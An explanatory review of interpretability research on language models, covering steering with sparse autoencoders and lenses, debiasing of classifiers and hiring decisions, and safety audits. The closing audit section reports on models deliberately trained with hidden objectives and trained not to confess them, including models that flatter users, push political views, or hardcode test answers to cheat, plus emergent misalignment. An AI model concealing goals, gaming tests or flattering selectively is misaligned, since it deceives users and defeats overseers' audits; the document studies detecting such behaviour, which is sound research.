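Prompting beat every interpretability method. Among those methods, the lenses usually needed the smallest edits and had the best trade-off between success and coherence, succeeding in roughly 50% to 60% of cases while the text stayed about as coherent as normal. The sparse autoencoders did worse partly because some of their latents were mislabelled. For example, a latent described as "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to be about beans.

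This test suits the lenses particularly well because they raise the score of the word whose appearance counts as success. They are less useful when no single word stands for the concept. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make a model write in French, and had to pick ten words to represent religion. No activation method was consistently good on these broader concepts, and prompting generally remained the best.

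The SAE edits moved the activations in directions nearly at right angles to those of the lens edits, even for topics on which both methods succeeded. Several quite different directions may therefore make a model write about the same thing, which makes it harder to claim that any one method has found the correct direction.

### What steering damages

With every activation method in AxBench, the model followed instructions less well as the steering became stronger. The concept rating mostly kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so a strong enough edit weakened even the concept it was supposed to add. Choosing the strength is therefore part of the method, and a fair test requires choosing it on different prompts from those used for the final score.

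At high strengths, every method Bhalla and colleagues tried made the model repeat itself. With the lenses, it repeated words related to the topic, such as "Yoga Yoga Yoga". With most of the other methods, the repetition was unrelated to yoga. One SAE edit for religion led the model to write that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim".

Milder edits can leave the text fluent but make it wrong. When Jørgensen and Hansen clamped an "ornithology" latent and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model wrote that he began life as a plain, mousey-looking bird and grew up in Argentina. AxBench doesn't rate accuracy, so a fluent, on-topic answer can score well even if it is false. Other edits mostly add irrelevant material. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The response scored 1.5 out of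 2.

The ratings can also be too low. The Disney answer got 0 for its concept, despite the birds. Another answer also got 0, although a "Spain" latent had made the model write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial run by Jørgensen and Hansen, students rated some aspects more generously than a language model did. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the language model favoured one steering method over another, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

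Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage and recommend it for research rather than for products. Their view seems right for SAEs in ordinary models, which weren't trained on such edits. Guide Labs tried to reduce the damage by including these edits in Steerling's training.

### Steering with Steerling's own concepts

In Steerling, each named concept already has a learned vector, so nobody has to search for a latent or average activations. Madsen and colleagues rescale the concept's vector K to length 1, which gives a direction e, and add it to the activations at every position the model has yet to fill in. They repeat this at every layer from a chosen one onward:

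activation ← activation + γe.

Fewer positions receive the edit as the model fills in words. To steer towards several concepts at once, the method adds their vectors before rescaling.

The same strength γ would affect some concepts much more than others, because their directions differ in how strongly they affect the output layer. The method therefore sets

γ = τ / (largest value of e · W over all tokens),

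where W is a token's vector in the output layer and τ is one target for all concepts. Suppose τ is 6. A concept that can raise some token's logit by 2 per unit of strength gets γ = 3, and one that can raise a logit by only 0.5 gets γ = 12. One setting then works reasonably well for many concepts, whereas AxBench had to search 14 strengths for each.

Suppressing a concept takes two steps. The first adds its direction with a negative sign. The second lowers the logits of tokens that the concept favours:

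new logit = old logit − s × max(0, e · W).

The maximum prevents the subtraction from raising the logits of tokens with a negative e · W. Suppose a publishing concept has an e · W of 2 for "publisher" and −1.5 for "problem", and s is 3. Plain subtraction lowers the logit of "publisher" by 3 × 2 = 6, as intended, but raises the logit of "problem" by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Madsen and colleagues saw this happen with "problem" and "breakpoints". With the maximum, the logit of "problem" does not change.

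This gate is simple and sensible, but it doesn't depend on built-in concepts. Anyone with a direction and access to a model's output layer could apply it to an ordinary model. It also ignores context, so it would lower the score of "press" as much in "press the button" as in "university press".

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a more direct way to suppress a concept, by removing its contribution in the concept module. The paper's example is a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit, where the aim is to stop the model from mentioning landlord and tenant law. Guide Labs' published steering scores measure how well steering adds concepts, so they don't show how well either form of suppression works.

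### How well Steerling steers

For the four steering phases in mid-training, Madsen and colleagues used a separate dataset of about 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual tokens. The passage-level labels from the main run were too coarse, because the model had to learn which positions should respond to an added vector.

A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, meaning fluency and coherence. The harmonic mean combines these two ratings:

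| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but prompting produced better text. After mid-training, the combined steering score was almost as high as the prompting score before mid-training. Mid-training may have improved prompting too, but the table of final results compares the two checkpoints only on steering.

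Prompting was also at a disadvantage here because these checkpoints were base models, which continue a text and aren't trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave the concept's name and description, and the model had to infer what to do with them. AxBench used instruction-tuned models, and prompting did especially well on the larger one. Guide Labs left out the steering losses when it later tuned Steerling to follow instructions, so the scores above don't show how its steering would compare with prompting in a chat assistant.

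In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues isolated the effect of the steering phases by running mid-training on 10 billion tokens twice, once with the phases and once without. The phases raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244, quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Most of the benefit was in quality, which suggests that the training mainly taught the model to keep its text coherent when a vector is added.

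### Why these scores can't be compared with AxBench

Steerling's score of 1.148 isn't directly comparable with the AxBench scores of 0.17 for SAEs and 1.07 for prompting, because AxBench also rates how well an answer follows the instruction. Much of the harm from strong steering shows up in that rating. If the answer about Beijing had been judged only on its concept (2) and quality (say 1, like its fluency), it would have scored 2 / (1/2 + 1) = 1.33 instead of 0.

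The order of averaging differs too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results, while the 1.148 comes from averaging each rating across answers before taking the harmonic mean. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, AxBench's method gives 0 and the other gives 1, even though each text failed on one rating. Madsen and colleagues also report a score using the stricter AxBench order, which was 0.963 for the mid-trained model.

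The models, concepts and prompts also differed, which can affect scores a great deal. Nguyen's evaluation of an earlier release used 100 concepts and 20 prompts. Steered text scored 0.783 for concept and 1.371 for quality, a harmonic mean of 0.997. Unsteered text scored 1.633 for quality, compared with 1.108 in the later evaluation. Since unsteered text from the same family of models differed by about half a point between two Guide Labs tests, nobody should draw strong conclusions from a difference between Guide Labs' test and someone else's.

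### Why the exact sum doesn't predict the steered text

According to Nguyen, Steerling can be steered because its linear concept module gives interventions "predictable effects". But the exact sum of contributions describes only the final activation, and the usual steering method edits earlier layers.

If the model adds γe at n layers, the final activation changes by

nγe + (changes in what the later attention and MLP layers add).

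The change in a token's logit is therefore

nγ(e · W) + (those changes) · W.

Only the first term, the direct effect, is known before the model runs. Suppose γ is 1, the method edits 4 layers, and the politics direction has an e · W of 2 for "vote". The direct effect is 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. If the later layers respond to the edited activations by lowering the logit for "vote" by 3, it rises by only 5. The concept module can divide up the new logit exactly, but only after the model has run. The calibration of γ uses only the direct effect, so it also leaves out the later layers' response.

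Editing the final sum avoids this uncertainty for the next token, but the transformer layers have already run, so they can't respond to the edit at that step. The edit could therefore raise the logit of "vote" without helping the model build a sentence in which "vote" makes sense. Editing an earlier layer changes the input to the layers after it, which may help the model fit the concept into the sentence, but the effect is less predictable.

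### Is a learned direction better than an estimated one?

Madsen and colleagues argue that Steerling is better suited to steering because its concept vectors are the model's own parameters. For an ordinary model, they say, a researcher has to estimate a direction from activations, and the result varies with the method. The SAE and lens edits do have different directions, but it doesn't follow that a built-in vector steers better.

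Steerling's history suggests that building concept vectors into a model is not enough to make steering reliable. The vectors were already parameters at the end of the main training run, but steering often failed for rarer concepts before the team trained the model on such edits.

AxBench also shows that researchers can learn a good direction for a model that was never designed to have one. ReFT-r1 freezes the weights of an ordinary model and trains a single direction for each concept. The direction is trained both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the model more likely to write responses that contain it. On the same models and labelled examples, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, compared with 0.239 for difference of means, which averages activations instead of training a direction. Training a direction does not always work this well, since another method that trained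 one only to steer averaged 0.026.

Steerling's training used concept labels throughout and was followed by steering training, which taught it to respond to its concept vectors. Comparing it with an SAE, which had neither, would not separate the effects of the labels, the steering training and the concept module. A fair comparison would use the same transformer without the module, trained on the same text. Researchers would then use the same labels to learn a direction for each concept, and give the model similar training in responding to those directions. The "express" part of the steering training, which rewards words typical of the concept, needs only a direction and an output layer, so it would apply directly to this model.

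| | No steering phases | With steering phases |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, with its concept module | 1.088 | 1.189 |
| Same transformer without the module, with directions learned from the same labels | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row comes from the experiment on 10 billion tokens. No published study appears to report results for the second, so we don't yet know whether the concept module itself improves steering. The test could use smaller transformers instead of another 8-billion-parameter model. Madsen and colleagues already trained some with and without the module, on the same kind of text, for their scaling study. They or others could learn directions in the plain versions, then steer both versions with the same concepts, prompts and ratings, including a rating for following instructions.

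## Which approach is better at removing bias?

For language models, the strongest evidence so far favours a simple post-hoc edit that uses neither a sparse autoencoder (SAE) nor a concept bottleneck. Built-in interpretability has worked better on structured data such as hospital records, where each input already has a meaning. The classic example is a model of pneumonia risk.

### A fault that doctors could see

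Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use such a model to decide which patients were safe to treat at home. It added up a separate term for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(heart disease) + …

The asthma term was negative, so asthma lowered the model's predicted risk of death. A term of −0.5, for instance, would multiply a patient's odds of dying by e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where they received extra treatment. But a hospital that relied on the model might have sent these patients home without that treatment.

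Anyone who looked at the asthma term could see the problem. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network for the same task. It was more accurate than their other models, but they decided it was too risky to use because a rule-based model had learned the asthma pattern and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. In the additive model, a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it without changing the other terms.

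This is harder when inputs are correlated. Suppose the records also listed inhaler prescriptions, and exactly the patients with asthma had one. Models A and B would then make identical predictions:

| | Asthma term | Inhaler term |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Model B after deleting the asthma term | 0 | −0.25 |
| Either model after retraining without asthma | 0 | −0.5 |

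Deleting the asthma term repairs model A but leaves half the fault in model B. Retraining without the asthma variable moves the whole fault into the inhaler term, where a doctor would have to recognise it again.

### Removing gender from a classifier by hand

Marks and colleagues (2024) tried a similar repair on ordinary language models, using a method called SHIFT. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender, and nothing in the labels indicated that it should detect profession instead.

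They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the SAE latents that most affect the probe's answers. There were 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Have a person inspect each latent and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers kept a latent for words like "RN" and "nurse", but rejected one for female-related words in biographies of women. In all, they rejected 55 latents for Pythia and 43 for Gemma.
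3. Set the rejected latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "worst group" is whichever of these four the probe classified least accurately:

| Method | Pythia, accuracy | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
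| Ablate random latents | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Ablate neurons, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrain | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the oracle's overall accuracy without using any gender labels. Retraining on biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the probe had little information about gender left to use. Neurons worked poorly in place of latents because the neurons that carried information about gender also helped to identify the profession.

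The closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches is between the concept bottleneck probe and SHIFT, which used the same language models and the same biased data. The probe received only 20 numbers per biography, each measuring how similar the biography's activation was to the activation for a keyword such as "hospital" or "tenure". On Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but SHIFT with retraining beat it on both models. However, the bottleneck was in the classifier, and the underlying language models had ordinary training, so the result is little evidence of how a model like Steerling-8B would compare.

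### How well the result held up

SHIFT's success on this dataset may depend little on its choice of latents. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M. Of the 55 rejected latents, 10 came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. Ablating just those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated.

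If most of the bias comes from individual words, deleting those words should also work. The post tested this by removing pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training set and training a new probe without an SAE. A probe on layer 1 reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was only 86.5%, so SHIFT with retraining still did better at the same layer. The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful, but does not claim that the method is bad.

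Later, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead of a person to judge the latents in step 2. The model judged most of the preselected latents interpretable, and scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81. Removing the human judge makes SHIFT much easier to run as a benchmark.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, include an automated version called spurious correlation removal (SCR). It picks the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute, sets them to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

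score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy).

On this scale, the original SHIFT ablations would score 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86 on Pythia and 8.3 / 27.3 = 0.30 on Gemma. SCR lacks SHIFT's main advantage because it needs labels for the unwanted attribute.

Most kinds of SAE scored worse on SCR as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting or absorption, which would leave part of the gender information in latents that were not ablated. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size and scored best at typical levels of sparsity. This advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

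These rankings may not be reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SCR five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.17 with 10 latents ablated and 0.35 with 500, so even the larger edit recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. With 500 latents, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be trustworthy.

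Scores with 500 latents also fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, scores from ablating many latents were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Chanin recommends against using SCR to evaluate SAEs. The benchmark's faults remove much of the evidence that newer SAEs are better at debiasing, though they don't prove that SAEs are bad at it.

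### Hiring decisions

Someone who already knows which attribute to remove may not need an SAE. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on a more realistic task in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to offer an interview. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

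Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, which kept bias close to zero in simple tests. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's bias rose from 2% to 11%, and three leading commercial models developed racial biases of 6–9% when they had to answer only yes or no. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. It persisted after the researchers removed all language about diversity from Meta's description.

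Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias in the Meta test, but the bias returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

The internal edit begins with the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as White and Black candidates, at each layer. The researchers divide each entry of this difference by its standard deviation, then rescale the result to a direction u of length 1. While the model reads a résumé, they move every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

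v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint. Suppose the White average measures 4 along u and the Black average measures 2, so b is 3. An activation that measures 4.5 moves to 3. The same happens at every token and layer, with separate directions for race and gender.

Moving the activation to the midpoint between the two groups reduced bias to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. Setting the measurement to 0 instead would move the activation far from both groups. In early trials, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

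The edits lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Neither measure shows whether the edited models still choose the best-qualified candidates.

Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés, so the edit was not fitted to the test data. The method needed examples labelled by race and gender, but no SAE. It requires access to the model's activations, so the researchers could test it only on the four open models. The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description.

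### What linear erasure can guarantee

The hiring edit is a form of linear concept erasure, which changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect an attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by repeatedly removing directions that reveal the attribute. Belrose and colleagues (2023), who introduced a method called LEACE, proved that making the groups' average activations identical is enough. A linear probe trained in the usual way can then do no better than by giving every text the same prediction.

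The hiring edit does not guarantee this. Suppose two groups' averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives (1, 1), and the edit removes only the part of the difference along that direction, which is (1.5, 1.5). This leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5), which a linear probe could still detect. In the hiring tests, any remaining information had little effect on decisions, and that effect matters more for fairness than whether a probe can find the information.

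Even perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. If an entry of the activation is always 0 for women and either −1 or 1 for men, equally often, its average is 0 for both groups, but a later layer could still separate them by taking the absolute value. According to Karvonen and Marks, older erasure methods are also hard to apply to today's language models, because they were designed for a single summary vector per text and need dense labels.

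Erasure methods need suitable data too. In SHIFT's training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the difference between the averages for men and women is also the difference between professors and nurses. Erasing it would remove information about profession along with gender. A person looking at latents can tell "she" from "nurse" even when the labels don't separate gender from profession, which is the best argument for using an SAE. If other data is available in which gender and profession vary separately, erasure is an obvious alternative that needs far fewer resources.

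Learned directions do not always transfer to new prompts. Dang Nguyen and Tan (2025), cited by Karvonen and Marks, searched for a set of directions representing race in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Removing these directions cut bias by about half, but the edit generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

### Does an SAE find a better direction?

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE to choose the direction to erase. They worked with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so that users can search for images with words. Their method, Select-and-Project, edits the vector of each image:

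1. Find the SAE latents whose scores differ most between images of men and images of women.
2. Train a classifier to predict gender from these latents' scores before the activation function.
3. Add up the latents' encoder vectors, weighted by the classifier, to get a single gender direction v.
4. Remove that direction from the image vector x:

x′ = x − ((x · v) / (v · v)) v.

The scores in step 2 are linear functions of x, so the classifier's output is x · v plus a constant. Select-and-Project is therefore a linear probe whose direction must be a combination of the selected encoder vectors, followed by ordinary linear erasure. Comparing it with an unrestricted linear probe trained on the same labelled images would show what the SAE adds, but the main comparison does not include such a probe.

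The researchers tested gender bias on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 images annotated with facial attributes such as hair colour. They compared the gender balance of the search results with that of the whole dataset, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match:

| Method | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| No edit | 0.114 |
| Standard SAE edit (set latents to zero and rebuild the vector) | 0.260 |
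| Select-and-Project | 0.079 |
| OrthoProj (removes bias directions from the text query) | 0.071 |
| BendVLM (edits the query and uses knowledge of the task) | 0.019 |
| Select-and-Project with BendVLM | 0.010 |

Select-and-Project alone reduced the divergence by 30% compared with the unedited model. The paper's reported 3.2-fold improvement is larger because it is measured against the usual way of using SAEs, which did worse than no edit at all. Select-and-Project did slightly worse than OrthoProj, which needs no SAE, although OrthoProj's score comes from another paper. The most useful result is that adding Select-and-Project to BendVLM nearly halved the divergence of BendVLM alone.

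A stronger version of the edit reduced the divergence to 0.035 but made CLIP worse at recognising hair colour. On the worst group, the score for ranking correct images above incorrect ones fell from 0.755 to 0.629. The version in the table blends the encoder vectors before the projection, which kept this score at 0.752 but left more bias.

The queries on FairFace, a demographically balanced set of faces, were based on stereotypes, such as "burglar". The standard SAE edit left about 1.3 times as much divergence as projecting out encoder vectors did. These results concern image search, so they don't show that the method would work on a model's written decisions.

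### Removing a concept or removing its influence

There appears to be no published debiasing test of Steerling, and Nguyen's suppression example did not involve a demographic concept. Madsen and colleagues propose that users examine the concepts behind an unwanted output to diagnose the problem, then correct it by steering. This is plausible for bias in what a text talks about, but less convincing for bias in decisions.

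Suppose Steerling reads two résumés that are identical except for the name, and has to answer "Yes" or "No". Its concepts might contribute to the logit of "Yes" as follows:

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| References to women | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Total after removing "references to women" | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Removing the gender concept widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.4. The bias is in the "relevant experience" score, which the transformer layers had already lowered after processing the name. The concept module would usefully show a user that this score differs between the résumés, but not why it differs. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, asthma was an input from the patient's record, so no earlier computation could have altered it.

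Lowering the logits of words like "she" and "woman" would achieve even less, because the answer contains neither. Suppressing words about a group changes what a model writes about, but debiasing has to stop group membership from affecting the answer. Subtracting the gender concept's vector in earlier layers might do this, as the hiring edit did in ordinary models. Researchers could test it by giving Steerling's instruction-tuned version the same résumés, if it can do the task well enough. They would also need to try a difference-of-means direction on the same model to tell whether the built-in concept helped.

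A model can recognise a demographic group without relying on stereotypes about it. This is often desirable, because a model needs to know a person's gender to choose the right pronoun. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect on both recognition and stereotyping. The best way to choose latents depended on the bias. Ablating latents chosen by their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still link names to demographic groups. For stereotypes about education, choosing latents by their correlation with the group worked better.

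### Why proxies survive

A proxy is information that stands in for a protected attribute, as the inhaler prescription does for asthma. Deleting names from résumés leaves many proxies in place. Karvonen and Marks tested one by removing the names and adding membership of an alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The internal edit reduced this bias to a low level, even though its race direction came from a dataset without these colleges.

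This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, but proxies may not all work that way. A model might infer a candidate's race from the college and let it influence the decision, but it might also have learned a preference for the college itself. Suppose these effects raise a candidate's score by 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. Removing the race direction eliminates the 0.3 but leaves the 0.2, because the preference for the college doesn't depend on the model's representation of race.

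A concept bottleneck has the same weakness. Its "universities" concept could carry the preference for a college, and setting a race concept to zero would not remove that preference. Concept leakage could also put information about race into a concept with an unrelated name. SAEs can spread this information over latents with harmless labels or leave it in the error term.

Removing a proxy is not always right. A nursing qualification correlates with gender but is relevant to a nursing job, so an edit that removed everything correlated with gender would make the model worse at choosing nurses. Someone has to decide which correlated information is legitimate to use. A readable model makes that decision easier if the proxy has its own term or concept, but people can still disagree about whether to keep it.

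Tests for bias have to cover proxies separately. If an evaluator changes only the name on a résumé, both versions list the same college, so any preference for that college doesn't show up and the model looks fair. The evaluator also has to vary colleges, clubs and addresses while keeping the candidate's qualifications the same, and will still find only the proxies they thought to vary.

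## Which approach is more useful for a safety audit?

In 2026, researchers compared auditing tools on models with hidden problems, and well-organised prompting found more of the problems than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for an inherently interpretable model, so the argument for using one in an audit is based mostly on what its design should allow.

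Audits also have different aims. An auditor looking for problems nobody has described needs leads to follow. A developer monitoring for a known problem needs a detector that works on new text and raises few false alarms. Anyone claiming that a problem is absent needs to know how often the audit would have missed it if it were there.

### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can score an audit only if they know what it should find. Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore set up an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a problem and other teams investigate it without knowing what the problem is. They trained their model to please reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg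 and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the teams' success to inspecting active latents.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can play it repeatedly. The investigator chats with the model, searches its training data by meaning and uses interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model.

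The investigator won 13% of its games under realistic conditions, and it often lost because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may be lower on other models, because Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game.

Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. SAEs were therefore useful alongside the training data, but this doesn't show that they could replace it. The search may have been unusually powerful because the training data included documents written for the experiment. A goal that arose by accident might have no document describing it.

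In 2025, OpenAI used SAEs to help explain emergent misalignment, a problem that nobody had planted in the model. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, the OpenAI team compared the model's SAE latents before and after fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect on the misbehaviour when the team steered with it. This is good evidence that SAEs can find a cause without a label chosen in advance. However, the team already knew that the model misbehaved and had a normal version for comparison, while an auditor may have neither advantage.

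### Fifty-six models with secrets

One game with one model is weak evidence of which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some expressed scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

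The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of tool and target 16 times:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue many varied texts, without the chat format | 58.0% |
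| Write the user's next message in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Answer many varied prompts after being given the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model writes the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write these inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

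White-box tools, which use the model's activations, helped only on some models. On models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

Black-box tools helped mainly with models trained on documents. Text continuation succeeded in over 80% of runs on these models, probably because it resembles their training. On the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. These results do not show that black-box tools would find most problems in a real model.

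The comparison may also have favored the best black-box tools over the SAE tool. The researchers capped the investigator's own writing at 25,000 tokens but did not count tool output. The text-continuation tool could therefore explore many prompts without using up that budget, while the SAE tool always used the same 50 generic prompts. This is partly a real advantage of the text-continuation tool, though, since trying many prompts is easy in practice.

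### A lead is not yet a finding

The SAE did best on the model that opposed AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. Two of the black-box tools each led to success in 15.

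Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a relevant clue. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have understood the clue, so the benchmark's results for SAEs depend partly on Haiku's ability to interpret them.

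A third model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped to find this. One likely reason is that an SAE shows only active latents, and a generic prompt doesn't activate latents that represent an Anthropic researcher. The black-box tool that writes the user's next message succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to vary.

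### Are planted problems too easy to find?

Fine-tuning a model on one strange behaviour can leave traces that an ordinary problem would not. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training small models, of about 1 billion parameters, to state false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food, or mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods, adjusted so that most of the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often.

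The training method still greatly affected how easily the interpretability tools could find the behaviour. The most realistic method mixed the unusual examples into one stage of the model's original training, and the resulting behaviour was often harder to find than one added afterwards. Behaviours that a model had learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still to find. The researchers found so little valid signal from SAEs that they left them out of the main comparison. The models tested are far smaller than those people use, but the results are a good reason to distrust a tool's score if it comes from only one kind of planted problem.

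Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched a model's answers to real users for unexpected behaviour instead of planting problems, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, read a piece of code containing the function "randomNum(max, min)" and misstated the range of numbers it could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

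The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe an activation in free text. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This was true of agents from three companies, and remained true after an AI system spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools.

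The tools' outputs usually included both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An attribution graph estimates such links, but the study did not test one. It also didn't allow the agents to ablate or steer anything, because an intervention could have given them the answer directly. The result is therefore evidence against inspecting lists of active latents, and weaker evidence about causal experiments. It also concerns explaining a behaviour someone has already noticed, which is only part of discovery.

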